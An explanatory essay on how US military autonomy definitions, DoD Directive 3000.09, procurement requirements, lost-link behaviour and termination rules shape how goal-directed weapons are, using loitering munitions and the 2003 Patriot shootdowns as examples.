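# How Military Definitions of Autonomy and Procurement Requirements Shape the Goal-Directedness of Weapons

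## What makes a weapon goal-directed, and how requirements reach the machine

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) defines autonomy roughly as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. This definition covers many older weapons. The first homing torpedo, which Germany built in the Second World War, ran straight for 400 metres and then steered itself toward the sound of a ship's propeller. By 2015, at least 30 countries had or were developing defensive guns and missiles that could shoot down incoming rockets while a human only supervised.

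Engineers share control over how such machines behave with the armed forces, which define autonomy in directives and doctrine and buy it through requirements (written statements of what a system must do), solicitations and contracts. These texts shape the objective a machine works toward and how freely it can pursue it. They matter most where radio contact fails, because an operator who cannot reach a weapon can neither choose its targets nor call it off. A buyer who wants the weapon to keep working anyway can ask for open-ended optimization, meaning pursuit of an objective with no fixed limit on means, area, time or number of targets. The buyer can also ask for a bounded task, for which people fix the targets, permitted actions, area and duration before the system starts. It is unsettled whether the demand to work without communications rewards open-ended optimization or whether bounded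 tasks can meet it, and much of the argument about these weapons depends on the answer.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

A system is goal-directed to the degree that it chooses actions by their expected effect on an objective and adapts them when circumstances change. Psychologists make a similar distinction in people, as *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes. Goal-directed behaviour depends on what the action will bring about, while habits and reflexes occur in much the same way whether or not the outcome is worth having.

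In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a primer from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin (2016) similarly divides control software into reflex-based and optimization-based control. A landmine uses reflex-based control, detonating if the weight on it lies between two set values. Optimization-based control combines a model of the world, a value function that scores outcomes against the goal, and rules for searching through possible actions. Boulanin's example is the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile for targets beyond the pilot's sight. Its software finds the quickest and most energy-efficient route to a target that somebody has already picked.

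A heat-seeking missile senses a hot engine and steers to keep closing on it. When the aircraft turns, the missile turns too, so its behaviour adapts, but only during a short flight and within a narrow field of view. A flare can draw a simple heat-seeking missile away because the missile's seeker registers heat and has no representation of an aircraft.

A loitering munition flies over an area, waits for or searches for a target, and destroys itself in the attack. Scharre and Horowitz point out that its sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's, but it can search a wider area for longer. They compare two anti-radar weapons, the American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and a speed above 1,200 kilometres an hour, which keeps it in the air for about four and a half minutes, so a crew has to fire it at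 a radar they already know about or waste it. The Harpy flies at up to 185 kilometres an hour over as much as 500 kilometres, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to find a radar that nobody had picked. Many loitering munitions, however, reportedly need an operator's approval before a strike, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022).

Boulanin cites a description by the NATO analyst Andrew Williams of a system that goes further and plans its own mission. An operator supplies only higher-level intent, and the system chooses among several courses of action to bring about the desired state. If told to suppress the radars along a coast, it might choose the routes, divide the work among several aircraft, and revise the routes and the division of work when it loses one. According to Williams, people could predict the overall activity of such an aircraft, though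 perhaps not its individual actions.

The three differ in how sophisticated the weapon is and in how tightly its task is bounded, and one does not determine the other. The Meteor optimizes closely, but a person chooses its target. A loitering munition can act almost by reflex, flying a fixed pattern and diving on the first signal that matches its stored list, yet its crew does not decide which object it will hit, or where or when.

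*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. On this measure, behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that assuming an objective predicts it better than chance. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A blind guess gives each move a probability of one half, for an average log-probability of −0.69. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction that assumes it seeks cheese scores −0.50, and the gain of 0.19 is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system with respect to an outcome it cannot affect. The maximum score rises with the number of choices and the number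 of options in each, so twenty choices in a row among four options allow a score of almost 28. A landmine makes one yes-or-no choice, so its maximum is 0.69, which a perfectly reliable mine reaches. The score alone therefore does not distinguish a reflex from deliberation, which requires changing the circumstances and checking whether the behaviour still serves the objective.

Everitt and colleagues used a slightly different measure for language models, based on how much of its own ability a model applies to a given goal. A score of zero means random action and one means the best result the model's skills would allow, so a weak model that uses all its ability can still score one. Most of the models they tested in the spring of 2025 fell short on simple block-building tasks, often because they took too few measurements of the blocks when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. Arghal,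 Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also examined a model's internal activity because behaviour alone can mislead. Failure may come from lack of skill, and a system with other goals may behave well while that serves them. None of these papers tests a weapon, but the same problem applies to weapons. A trial on a firing range is a behavioural test, and good results there do not establish what the weapon will do in surroundings the range did not reproduce.

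### From a written need to a fielded weapon

A weapon's behaviour starts with a need that someone in an armed force writes down. The United States is changing how this is done. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (August 2025) ordered an overhaul of joint requirements, with earlier involvement of industry. The U.S. Air Force followed in July 2026 with its *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process*, which directs staff to define "operational problems and mission outcomes" and to move away from solutions conceived in advance. A new document then lists the performance attributes the system needs, including "Minimum Viable Attributes" for the first delivery, and later versions build on those.

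A requirement that specifies an outcome sets a wider goal than one that specifies a solution. Suppose one requirement calls for a weapon that destroys a radar at coordinates an operator supplies, and another calls for a way to keep enemy radars along a strait from tracking friendly aircraft. A cruise missile meets the first. Decoys, jammers or a standing patrol of armed drones might meet the second, which sets no limit on targets or time. The second requirement does not demand open-ended optimization, and a firm could meet it with a tightly bounded weapon, but it leaves people later in the process to decide how bounded the weapon will be.

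Next, the buying office issues a solicitation, or call for proposals, and its scoring can influence what goal the weapon is designed to pursue. Awarding points for targets found per flight gives bidders a reason to offer long searches, but if the points are for staying inside a boundary and breaking off on command, bidders will concentrate on those abilities.

The contract then includes a specification with figures for range, endurance, target types and radio equipment, and these figures can stay in force for decades. In *Autonomous Systems*, a 2015 NATO volume, Williams and Scharre quote the American general Mike Hostage as saying that the F-22 fighter had obsolete computers when it was new because the acquisition specification called for them. The endurance requirement can also shape a weapon's goal. Harpy's seeker is much like HARM's, but Harpy can hunt for targets because it flies for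 hours rather than minutes.

Programmers have to turn all this into rules or an objective that a computer can handle. The vaguer the task, Boulanin notes, the harder it is to state as a mathematical problem, and outcomes that call for qualitative judgment are difficult because nobody can score them objectively. Programmers will probably substitute something they can count. They might, for example, measure safe passage through the strait by the number of radars destroyed, and the software would then give no weight to whatever the count omits. Programmers can narrow the goal again with hard rules, such as a ban on attacks outside certain coordinates or after a certain hour. Where developers train the software by reward, the choice of reward does much to define the goal. Scharre's chapter in the NATO volume describes the result as a transfer of authority. With an autonomous weapon, the decision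 to engage a particular target passes from the soldier on the battlefield to the engineers, testers and evaluators who set the criteria beforehand.

Testing determines which behaviour counts as success. A trial that scores only hits favours persistence, whereas one that cuts the radio link during an attack can also check that the weapon stays within its limits. Urgency shortens testing. For the most pressing combat needs, the U.S. Air Force wants a first capability within six months if little integration is needed, and within twelve otherwise. The air commander may also relax the operational test requirement by one level of technological maturity to speed up fielding. These exceptions apply only to one theatre's immediate needs, not to the whole fleet.

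After a weapon is fielded, units can still adjust how it is used by setting areas and time limits, and doctrine also governs its use. Scharre and Horowitz describe air-to-air missiles that receive no data on a particular aircraft before launch. Such a missile flies to a point, switches on its seeker and searches for anything that meets its parameters. Pilots rely on tactics to ensure that only the aircraft they mean to hit are in the seeker's view when it switches on. This narrowing of targets comes from the pilots' training, so inspecting the missile alone would not reveal it.

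### What a machine does when the link fails

Lost link occurs when an uncrewed system can no longer communicate with its operator. *Lost Link*, from the pilot-training site CFI Notebook, lists the ordinary causes as interference, equipment malfunction, terrain and distance. War makes each of them worse. Radio signals weaken with distance, so a jammer near the aircraft can drown out the signal from an operator far behind it. Hills and the curve of the earth block the direct path, especially for anything flying low. A crew may also plan to lose contact. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a manual page for a small tactical drone, explains that the aircraft by default continues any mission plan under way, because a loss of communication is expected when its "stealth switch" is on.

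Militaries want drones that can keep operating without contact, because a drone that turns for home whenever it loses contact is of little use against an enemy who jams constantly. Williams and Scharre list continued operation in such conditions as an advantage of autonomy, and Scharre names hunting mobile targets in those conditions as one potential offensive use.

A machine that loses its link to its operator can do four things: stop, return, finish an attack already chosen, or go on looking for targets. Stopping may mean hovering, circling or landing. A cruise missile finishes a chosen attack when it flies on to a fixed target that a commander has approved. Scharre's list of options for an armed aircraft also includes continuing with surveillance alone, which lets the aircraft carry on with its mission without firing. He also asks whether the aircraft should shoot back when attacked, a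 question that could arise under any of the first four options.

On many drones, the operator can set how the aircraft responds to a lost link. Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures* (2024) says that the company's X10 hovers, or continues an automated task already under way, until a timer runs out, and then follows the return behaviour that the operator configured before flight. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a student project with the research organisation MITRE, found that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made the aircraft harder for air traffic controllers to predict.

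The response to a lost link can also be a goal-directed choice. In *Optimal Lost-Link Policies for Unmanned Aircraft*, Kim, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) studied an uncrewed aircraft watching a wildfire alongside crewed ones. They computed a policy that weighs the reward of continued surveillance against the risk of a malfunction or a collision, and extended the model to allow for the link coming back. A timer can also meet a requirement to cope with lost link, but people fix its response in advance, whereas the policy's response depends on how they valued the mission against the danger.

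A requirement that a weapon operate without communications can mean several things. A weapon that must finish a chosen attack under jamming may need very capable navigation and target recognition, but a person has already chosen the target. The machine chooses the target only if it must keep searching after it loses contact, and even then people can limit the area it searches, how long it operates or how many attacks it makes.

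### Five questions for any weapon

Five questions bring out these differences, and they apply to a directive or a contract as well as to a missile.

1. Who chooses the target? An operator may pick one object or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, or may name only a class and leave the machine to find members of it. US policy draws its legal line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons at about this point.
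2. How wide is the choice of means? A machine may follow a fixed route and a fixed rule of attack, or it may select routes, sensors, weapons and partners by their expected effect.
3. What limits apply in time and area? Scharre and Horowitz see a significantly different risk in a static weapon than in a mobile one, and in a weapon confined to a small area than in one that patrols widely.
4. What happens on lost link? A text that requires a weapon to "continue the mission" leaves this open unless it also states which of the four behaviours it means.
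5. What ends the task? An operator's command can end it, though only while the link holds. Otherwise the end has to come from a preset limit, from the system's own software, or from the weapon destroying itself or running out of fuel.

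## How the US directive divides autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, centers on who chooses the target. It sets the Pentagon's rules for designing, buying, testing and using weapons with autonomous functions. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the original, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks replaced it with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both versions sort weapons into classes, and a weapon's class largely determines whether top officials must approve it before anyone develops or fields it.

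### The definitions

Under the 2023 text, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised weapons also count as autonomous. A person can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the weapon can fire without that person's approval.

A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may search for possible targets, track and identify them, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer the weapon to impact. The operator must still decide which targets to attack.

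Much therefore depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The 2012 version did not define the phrase, so a programme office could argue that every enemy tank of one model was a group. The 2023 version rules this out by requiring a group to be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels, and by excluding general classes of target and particular models.

The Pentagon also changed its definition of target selection, with a less clear effect. In 2012 selection was the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, which describes a decision. In 2023 it became the "identification" of a target for engagement, which sounds closer to recognition, a task the directive lets software do in a semi-autonomous weapon. The words "for engagement" presumably distinguish selection from recognition. If software outlines six tanks on a screen and a person marks one for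 attack, the software has identified the tanks but the person has selected the target.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role, not on the sophistication of the technology. A missile that plans its own route, divides the work with other missiles and recognises ships with a neural network is semi-autonomous if a person picked the ship, while the much simpler Harpy is arguably autonomous. The breadth of the goal doesn't affect the classification either. A weapon that may attack any radar within one square kilometre for ten minutes is in the same class as one that may do so across a whole country for a day. The directive deals with time and area separately, as design standards, and with AI and changing software mainly through testing.

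### One munition, three orders

Suppose an army buys a loitering munition with a camera and software that recognises tanks. An operator marks a tank on the video feed, and the munition follows that tank and dives on it. This use is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead marks a formation of six tanks and leaves the munition to pick one, the use is still semi-autonomous, because a person selected the group from which the software chose.

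If the operator instead sends the same munition into a valley to attack any tank of a certain model, the directive counts it as an autonomous weapon, even though its hardware and software are unchanged and its final dive looks the same. A smaller valley would bound the task more tightly, but the weapon would still be classed as autonomous.

The order to attack a formation is the hardest of the three to classify because formations move. The 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive leaves unclear whether the swarm may search the area for the individual tanks. If the drones cannot distinguish the formation's tanks from others of the same model, they are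 in practice hunting for any tank of that model, which the 2023 definition was supposed to rule out. The directive sets no limit on how far a group may spread, or how old the sighting may be, before the group no longer counts as the one the operator selected.

### What "intended to" does

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets alone, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one whose owners intend it to engage only targets an operator has selected. Because the first definition depends on capability and the second on intent, a drone that can select and engage targets alone fits both as written if the army intends to use it only against targets an operator has selected.

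The rules on senior review settle most such cases, again based on how the weapon is intended to function. A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Evidence of that intention would be in the requirement, the operating concept, the training manual and the operator's menus.

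This wording has a practical reason. A definition based purely on what a weapon can do would have sent a good part of the existing missile stock to senior review, because many ordinary guided missiles can hit something that nobody selected. Some "fire and forget" missiles, for instance, lock on only after launch, and their crews rely on tactics to keep everything but the selected targets out of the seeker's view (the acquisition basket, in the directive's terms). The directive counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if the tactics "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the basket when the seeker switches on.

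A drawback of the directive's definition is that the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on how people use them. "Maximize the probability" sets no minimum, so tactics that work nine times in ten could qualify if no better ones exist. Tactics also become less reliable on longer flights, because other vehicles have more time to move into the area the seeker searches. If a crew fired the same missile toward an area where it had selected no target and let the seeker find one, the crew would be using it as an autonomous weapon.

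### Who has to approve a weapon

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for officials who want to develop or field a weapon. They first check whether the weapon is substantially the same as one that has already passed senior review, or whether it is intended only for semi-autonomous use. If either is true, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process.

Three kinds of autonomous use also escape senior review:

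- An operator-supervised weapon may defend a base with people in it, or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. It may select only materiel as its target, such as an incoming missile, and not people.
- An operator-supervised weapon may defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against materiel.
- Any autonomous weapon may use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. The 2012 version gave some forms of electronic attack as an example.

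Everything else needs senior review twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The first review covers the design, the risks to anything that is not a target, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. The second requires test results, a completed legal review and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. For a weapon that fails, the last box in the flowchart reads "Do not develop or field the system."

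The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the trade publication Breaking Defense that much depended on the word "defending", because almost any attack by a drone in enemy territory could count as self-defence. He gave the example of a robot dog carrying supplies and an autonomous cannon. If it wandered near a tank formation, it could open fire without anyone having sought senior approval, as long as it did not target humans. Tanks usually have people inside, so the limit on targeting humans might not protect them.

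The 2023 version also extended the exemption for defending bases and crewed platforms to networked weapons located elsewhere. According to Breaking Defense, such a weapon may still fire when the network is down and its remote supervisor can neither see nor stop it. The directive does not address this case directly, but its definition of an operator-supervised weapon casts doubt on that reading. Under the definition, people must be able to intervene even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A weapon that nobody could stop under jamming would arguably not be operator-supervised, and would then need review.

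The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unexploded ordnance or mines. The exclusion of mines does not follow from the definitions, because a mine attacks without any person choosing the victim.

Early research does not need senior review either. For major programmes, formal development starts at Milestone B, the Pentagon's decision point for full engineering work. For others, it starts after the preliminary design review. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, said in 2023 that it "does not cover S&T" (science and technology). Breaking Defense noted that the most advanced American projects, including the Air Force's uncrewed aircraft to accompany fighters, were still at that stage. Before the first review, engineers may therefore have spent years deciding what a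 weapon optimizes and how. Calling a weapon a prototype does not avoid the second review, because the Pentagon's definition of fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need." The 2012 version let the three reviewing officials request a waiver but expressly excluded the legal review from it. The 2023 version lets any one of four officials make the request and drops the sentence that protected the legal review. However, a separate paragraph, which the waiver clause does not mention, still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

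### The incentive to declare a semi-autonomous use

Senior review takes time and gives several officials the chance to refuse. A programme office can avoid it by declaring that an operator will select every target. The directive calls for acquisition guidance requiring the office to document this determination before development and again before fielding. But the working group that can advise on whether a weapon needs review does so only when a service or agency asks. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, complained in 2023 that it was unclear who decides that a review is necessary.

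An office can honour such a declaration by buying a weapon that cannot attack until an operator has chosen the target, or by buying one that can and having its units not use that ability. Just Security gives Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones as an example of weapons that can do more than they are used for. With the company's Lattice software, they can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final call on each attack. The Altius shows that a weapon with wider abilities can be used as a semi-autonomous one, but not that anyone chose this arrangement to escape review. There are other good reasons for it, including doubts about the software's reliability.

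Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions, and a programme that adds an autonomous mode to an existing weapon needs the full senior review. Declaring a semi-autonomous use therefore only postpones the review. But by the time the review is due, the weapon exists, units have trained with it, and the change may be just a software update. In a war, waiving the review would be the quickest way to make the change.

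For weapons that have to work under jamming, the same rule gives buyers a reason to limit the weapon's choice of target. A service can skip senior review if an operator picks the ship or formation before the communications link drops, but it needs approval from senior Pentagon officials if the munition has to look for targets afterwards. The rule gives no similar reason to prefer a short flight or a small operating area, because neither affects whether the weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous.

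### How many weapons have gone through review

In March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense suggested that either no programme had combined the features that trigger review, or those that did had received waivers. Another possible explanation is that offices had classified their weapons, correctly or not, as semi-autonomous or defensive.

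Since then officials have become less forthcoming. When civil society groups asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through review, an official replied that he could not comment on individual systems. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of similar refusals, with one exception. At a conference that August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said "We have started that process", adding that the details were "not unclassified". At least one review under the new rules had therefore probably begun by then, but it is unclear from the remark how many there were or how they ended.

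Congress has since required the defence secretary, under the defence act for 2025, to report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers. According to ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, each notice must reach the defence committees within 30 days, explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and give the expected duration, and it may include a classified annex. The committees may therefore know how many waivers there have been while the public does not. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service described these duties without giving a figure for reviews or waivers, and wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons.

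### Critics, defenders and proposals to redraw the line

Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response, mainly because it prohibits no autonomous weapon, not even one that targets people, and instead requires approval, which can be waived. The group also objected to several wording changes, including one to the definition of "unintended engagement". The 2012 directive defined this as force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not mean to target, and the 2023 directive changed it to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the new wording would leave out indirect harm to civilians, while a Pentagon official said it was meant to broaden the definition. The practical difference may be small, since both versions count unacceptable collateral damage as unintended.

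Horowitz accepted the central point and did not consider it a fault. When the Pentagon released the new version, he told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change" and that no particular kind of weapon was off limits under the directive. Instead, he said, the policy sets requirements, which the revision was meant to clarify for people inside and outside the Pentagon. The working group gathers the information senior officials need, and they still make the decisions. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group, thought the clearer procedure would give project managers "a green light" because they now knew which criteria they had to meet.

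Horowitz and his critics largely agree on what the directive does but disagree about whether a procedure is enough without a prohibition. Horowitz's case depends on officials applying the procedure rigorously, which outsiders cannot easily check while the Pentagon will not discuss its reviews. Clearer rules might also weaken the incentive to declare a semi-autonomous use, because there is less reason to avoid a predictable review.

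Officials do not always describe the policy accurately. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report by NOTUS, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require an operator in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention once activated, and some such weapons do not need senior review.

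In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review process into law and set up a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Horowitz told NOTUS that the directive's 2023 text could adapt to new technology, but that Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions to use force into law.

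The Just Security article recommends keeping the categories but tightening them. It mainly calls for the Pentagon to state how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, with guidance for cases such as the tanks that scatter. This modest change would greatly affect weapons that lose contact in flight, because it would determine how long an operator's choice remains valid after the operator can no longer see the target. The article also calls for the Pentagon to say how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps.

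*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, while the important choices are moving into orchestration software, which assigns tasks and targets across many uncrewed systems. Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon system more broadly, as any agent, physical or software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. They want the United States to field such software faster and bring it under the rules as it does so.

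Bondar and Mande's CSIS proposal addresses a gap in the directive. Suppose orchestration software picks a tank and sends a drone to destroy it. The drone alone does not fit the autonomous definition, because the software selects its target. It does not fit the semi-autonomous definition either, because the directive defines an operator as a person and no person chose the tank. A reviewer could treat the software and the drone together as one autonomous weapon system, but the directive does not call for this, and it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The CSIS proposal, however, could cover too much. It would include any agent inside the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which might include software that only sorts intelligence reports or recommends targets for a person to approve. Its formal definition is narrower and leaves out software that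 waits for approval, because such software does not engage targets without further human intervention.

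## What the US directive says about human judgment, lost links and stopping

The directive's weapon classes mainly determine who must approve a weapon. Other clauses apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior review. These clauses cover how much people must decide, when a weapon has to stop and what counts as a failure, so they more directly affect what a weapon may do once its operators lose contact with it.

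### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under both the 2012 and 2023 versions, a weapon's design must let the people in charge of it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version defines the phrase, though both have glossaries that define minor terms such as "operating state". A separate paragraph requires the people who authorize, direct or operate weapons to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. Neither paragraph requires a person to approve each attack.

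People can therefore exercise the judgment well before an attack, while planning it. The Department of Defense's 2023 text makes this clearer than its 2012 text did. Officials reviewing a weapon before development must check that people can exercise judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", a phrase the 2012 text lacked. Suppose a commander studies a stretch of sea, confirms that no civilian ships are due, picks a munition that recognises warships, and confines it to an area 20 kilometres across for 40 minutes. The commander has exercised judgment over the use of force without seeing the ship that the munition hits.

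Even an officer responsible for weapons requirements has misread the directive. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who headed the capabilities and requirements division of the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes the remark and calls it "simply wrong". A requirements officer who believes in such a rule may write it into a specification, making the weapon more tightly bounded than the policy demands, while another officer may leave it out.

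The phrase is in the directive partly because of how the drafters defined autonomy. According to Saxon (2016), in *A human touch*, a book chapter on the directive's origins, they built the definition around selecting and engaging targets because they wanted to focus on lethality, the function where human judgment and the law of armed conflict both apply. They could have started from navigation, learning or mission planning instead. As a result, a machine's freedom to choose its own routes and tactics received less attention than its freedom to choose targets.

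American diplomats have defended the vagueness as deliberate. In a 2016 statement described by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said that the right level of judgment changes with a weapon's operating environment. The argument has merit. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles may have seconds, and could lose the ship if they had to make a separate decision on each missile. An army deciding whether to attack a parked truck in a town may have an hour. A single fixed level would be too strict for the ship or too lax for the town. In a line-by-line commentary on the revision for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre called the phrase a centerpiece of the American position in UN talks and thought a change to it by the Pentagon would have been very significant.

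Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that human judgment is essential for complying with the law of war, but complained that the revision missed an opportunity to clear up the ambiguity of the 2012 directive. The complaint is strongest for procurement, because a contractor can test whether a munition stays inside a boundary, but cannot test whether it permits an "appropriate" amount of judgment until someone defines "appropriate" as an observable condition. The Pentagon partly acknowledged this problem in the 2023 directive, which assigns officials to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for weapons and for the Pentagon's AI principles but includes no such requirement for judgment itself.

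Congress may adopt the phrase more widely without defining it. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve.

Saxon expects that the growing speed of autonomous technology, and the pressure to use it for military advantage, will make the directive's standard for human judgment ineffective and eventually irrelevant. He compares the standard with "coactive design", an approach in which engineers plan how people and machines will depend on each other throughout a task. His argument is convincing for judgment at the moment of attack but weaker for judgment during planning, which can be slow even if the weapon is fast. However, commanders under pressure may also come to plan with software at a pace that leaves little time for thought.

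### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents during the invasion of Iraq show that an operator's power to veto an attack can offer little protection. The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies radar tracks and can either recommend an engagement or, in automatic mode, carry it out. On 23 March 2003, a U.S. Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

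The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reconstructed the Tornado's loss in a 2004 report. The Patriot software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and so as a threat to the battery. The crew sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly and got no reply, probably because its identification equipment had failed. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The board found that they had followed the self-defence rules then in force.

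It also found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered many types from around the world instead of the threat in Iraq. The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them identify the Tornado. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

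The Navy aircraft was shot down after a different sequence of events. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the radar showed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers brought to readiness. Nobody ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched once they were ready.

So a human decision preceded the first shootdown, and in the second, people could have prevented the launch but didn't realise they were permitting one. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. That suited the heavy missile attacks the army had prepared for, but in Iraq there were few missiles and tens of thousands of friendly flights. The task force wanted operators to be more involved and have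 more control.

A veto amounts to judgment only if the person holding it has enough time, a source of information other than the machine's own classification, and some reason to doubt that classification. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide, with very little independent information or reason for doubt. A reviewer could still have said that the Patriot allowed an "appropriate" level of judgment, since operators could supervise the system throughout and withhold fire. The inquiry's findings lend some support to the directive's emphasis on planning. In March 2003, the most useful judgments were probably those that could have been made before the engagement, such as narrowing the criteria to missiles that Iraq might have, or keeping a battery without its communications equipment from firing on its own authority.

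More time and better information don't guarantee a good decision either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an Army Ranger platoon during a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. After twenty hours, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to engage, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still concludes that people should keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, with AI informing them and flagging contradictions, but allows that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude. The episode is weak evidence that software would have decided worse, but better evidence that human control makes responsibility clear, because Ramos could immediately tell the commander who had made the decision.

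### When a weapon must end an engagement

The termination rule is the most important clause for a weapon out of contact. In 2012, the Department of Defense required a weapon to complete its engagements within the timeframe commanders and operators intended. If it could not, it had to terminate them or "seek additional human operator input" before continuing. The 2023 version keeps this structure but also requires the weapon to stay within the intended geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints".

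The 2023 wording closed a gap by requiring a weapon to stay within a limit on area as well as time. A munition with a 40-minute limit and a speed of 180 kilometres an hour can travel 120 kilometres before time runs out. Under the 2012 wording, it could have met the time limit while attacking something far from anything the commander had considered.

The 2023 revision also changed the requirement that a weapon "seek" more input to a requirement that it "obtain" it. The difference matters most when communications are cut off, though nothing suggests that the drafters had that case in mind. A weapon that sends a request into a jammed channel has sought input but not obtained it, so the 2023 text does not allow it to continue.

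Consider the munition hunting warships in its 20-kilometre box, and suppose that jamming cuts the link after five minutes. The rule doesn't tell it to stop at that point. It can go on working for the remaining 35 minutes, because it is still within the limits its commander set. If it is chasing a ship that crosses the boundary, or if the 40 minutes run out, it can no longer complete the engagement as intended. With a working link it could ask for an extension. Without one, termination is the only option left. (If the munition is semi-autonomous, of course, an operator must already have selected the ship.)

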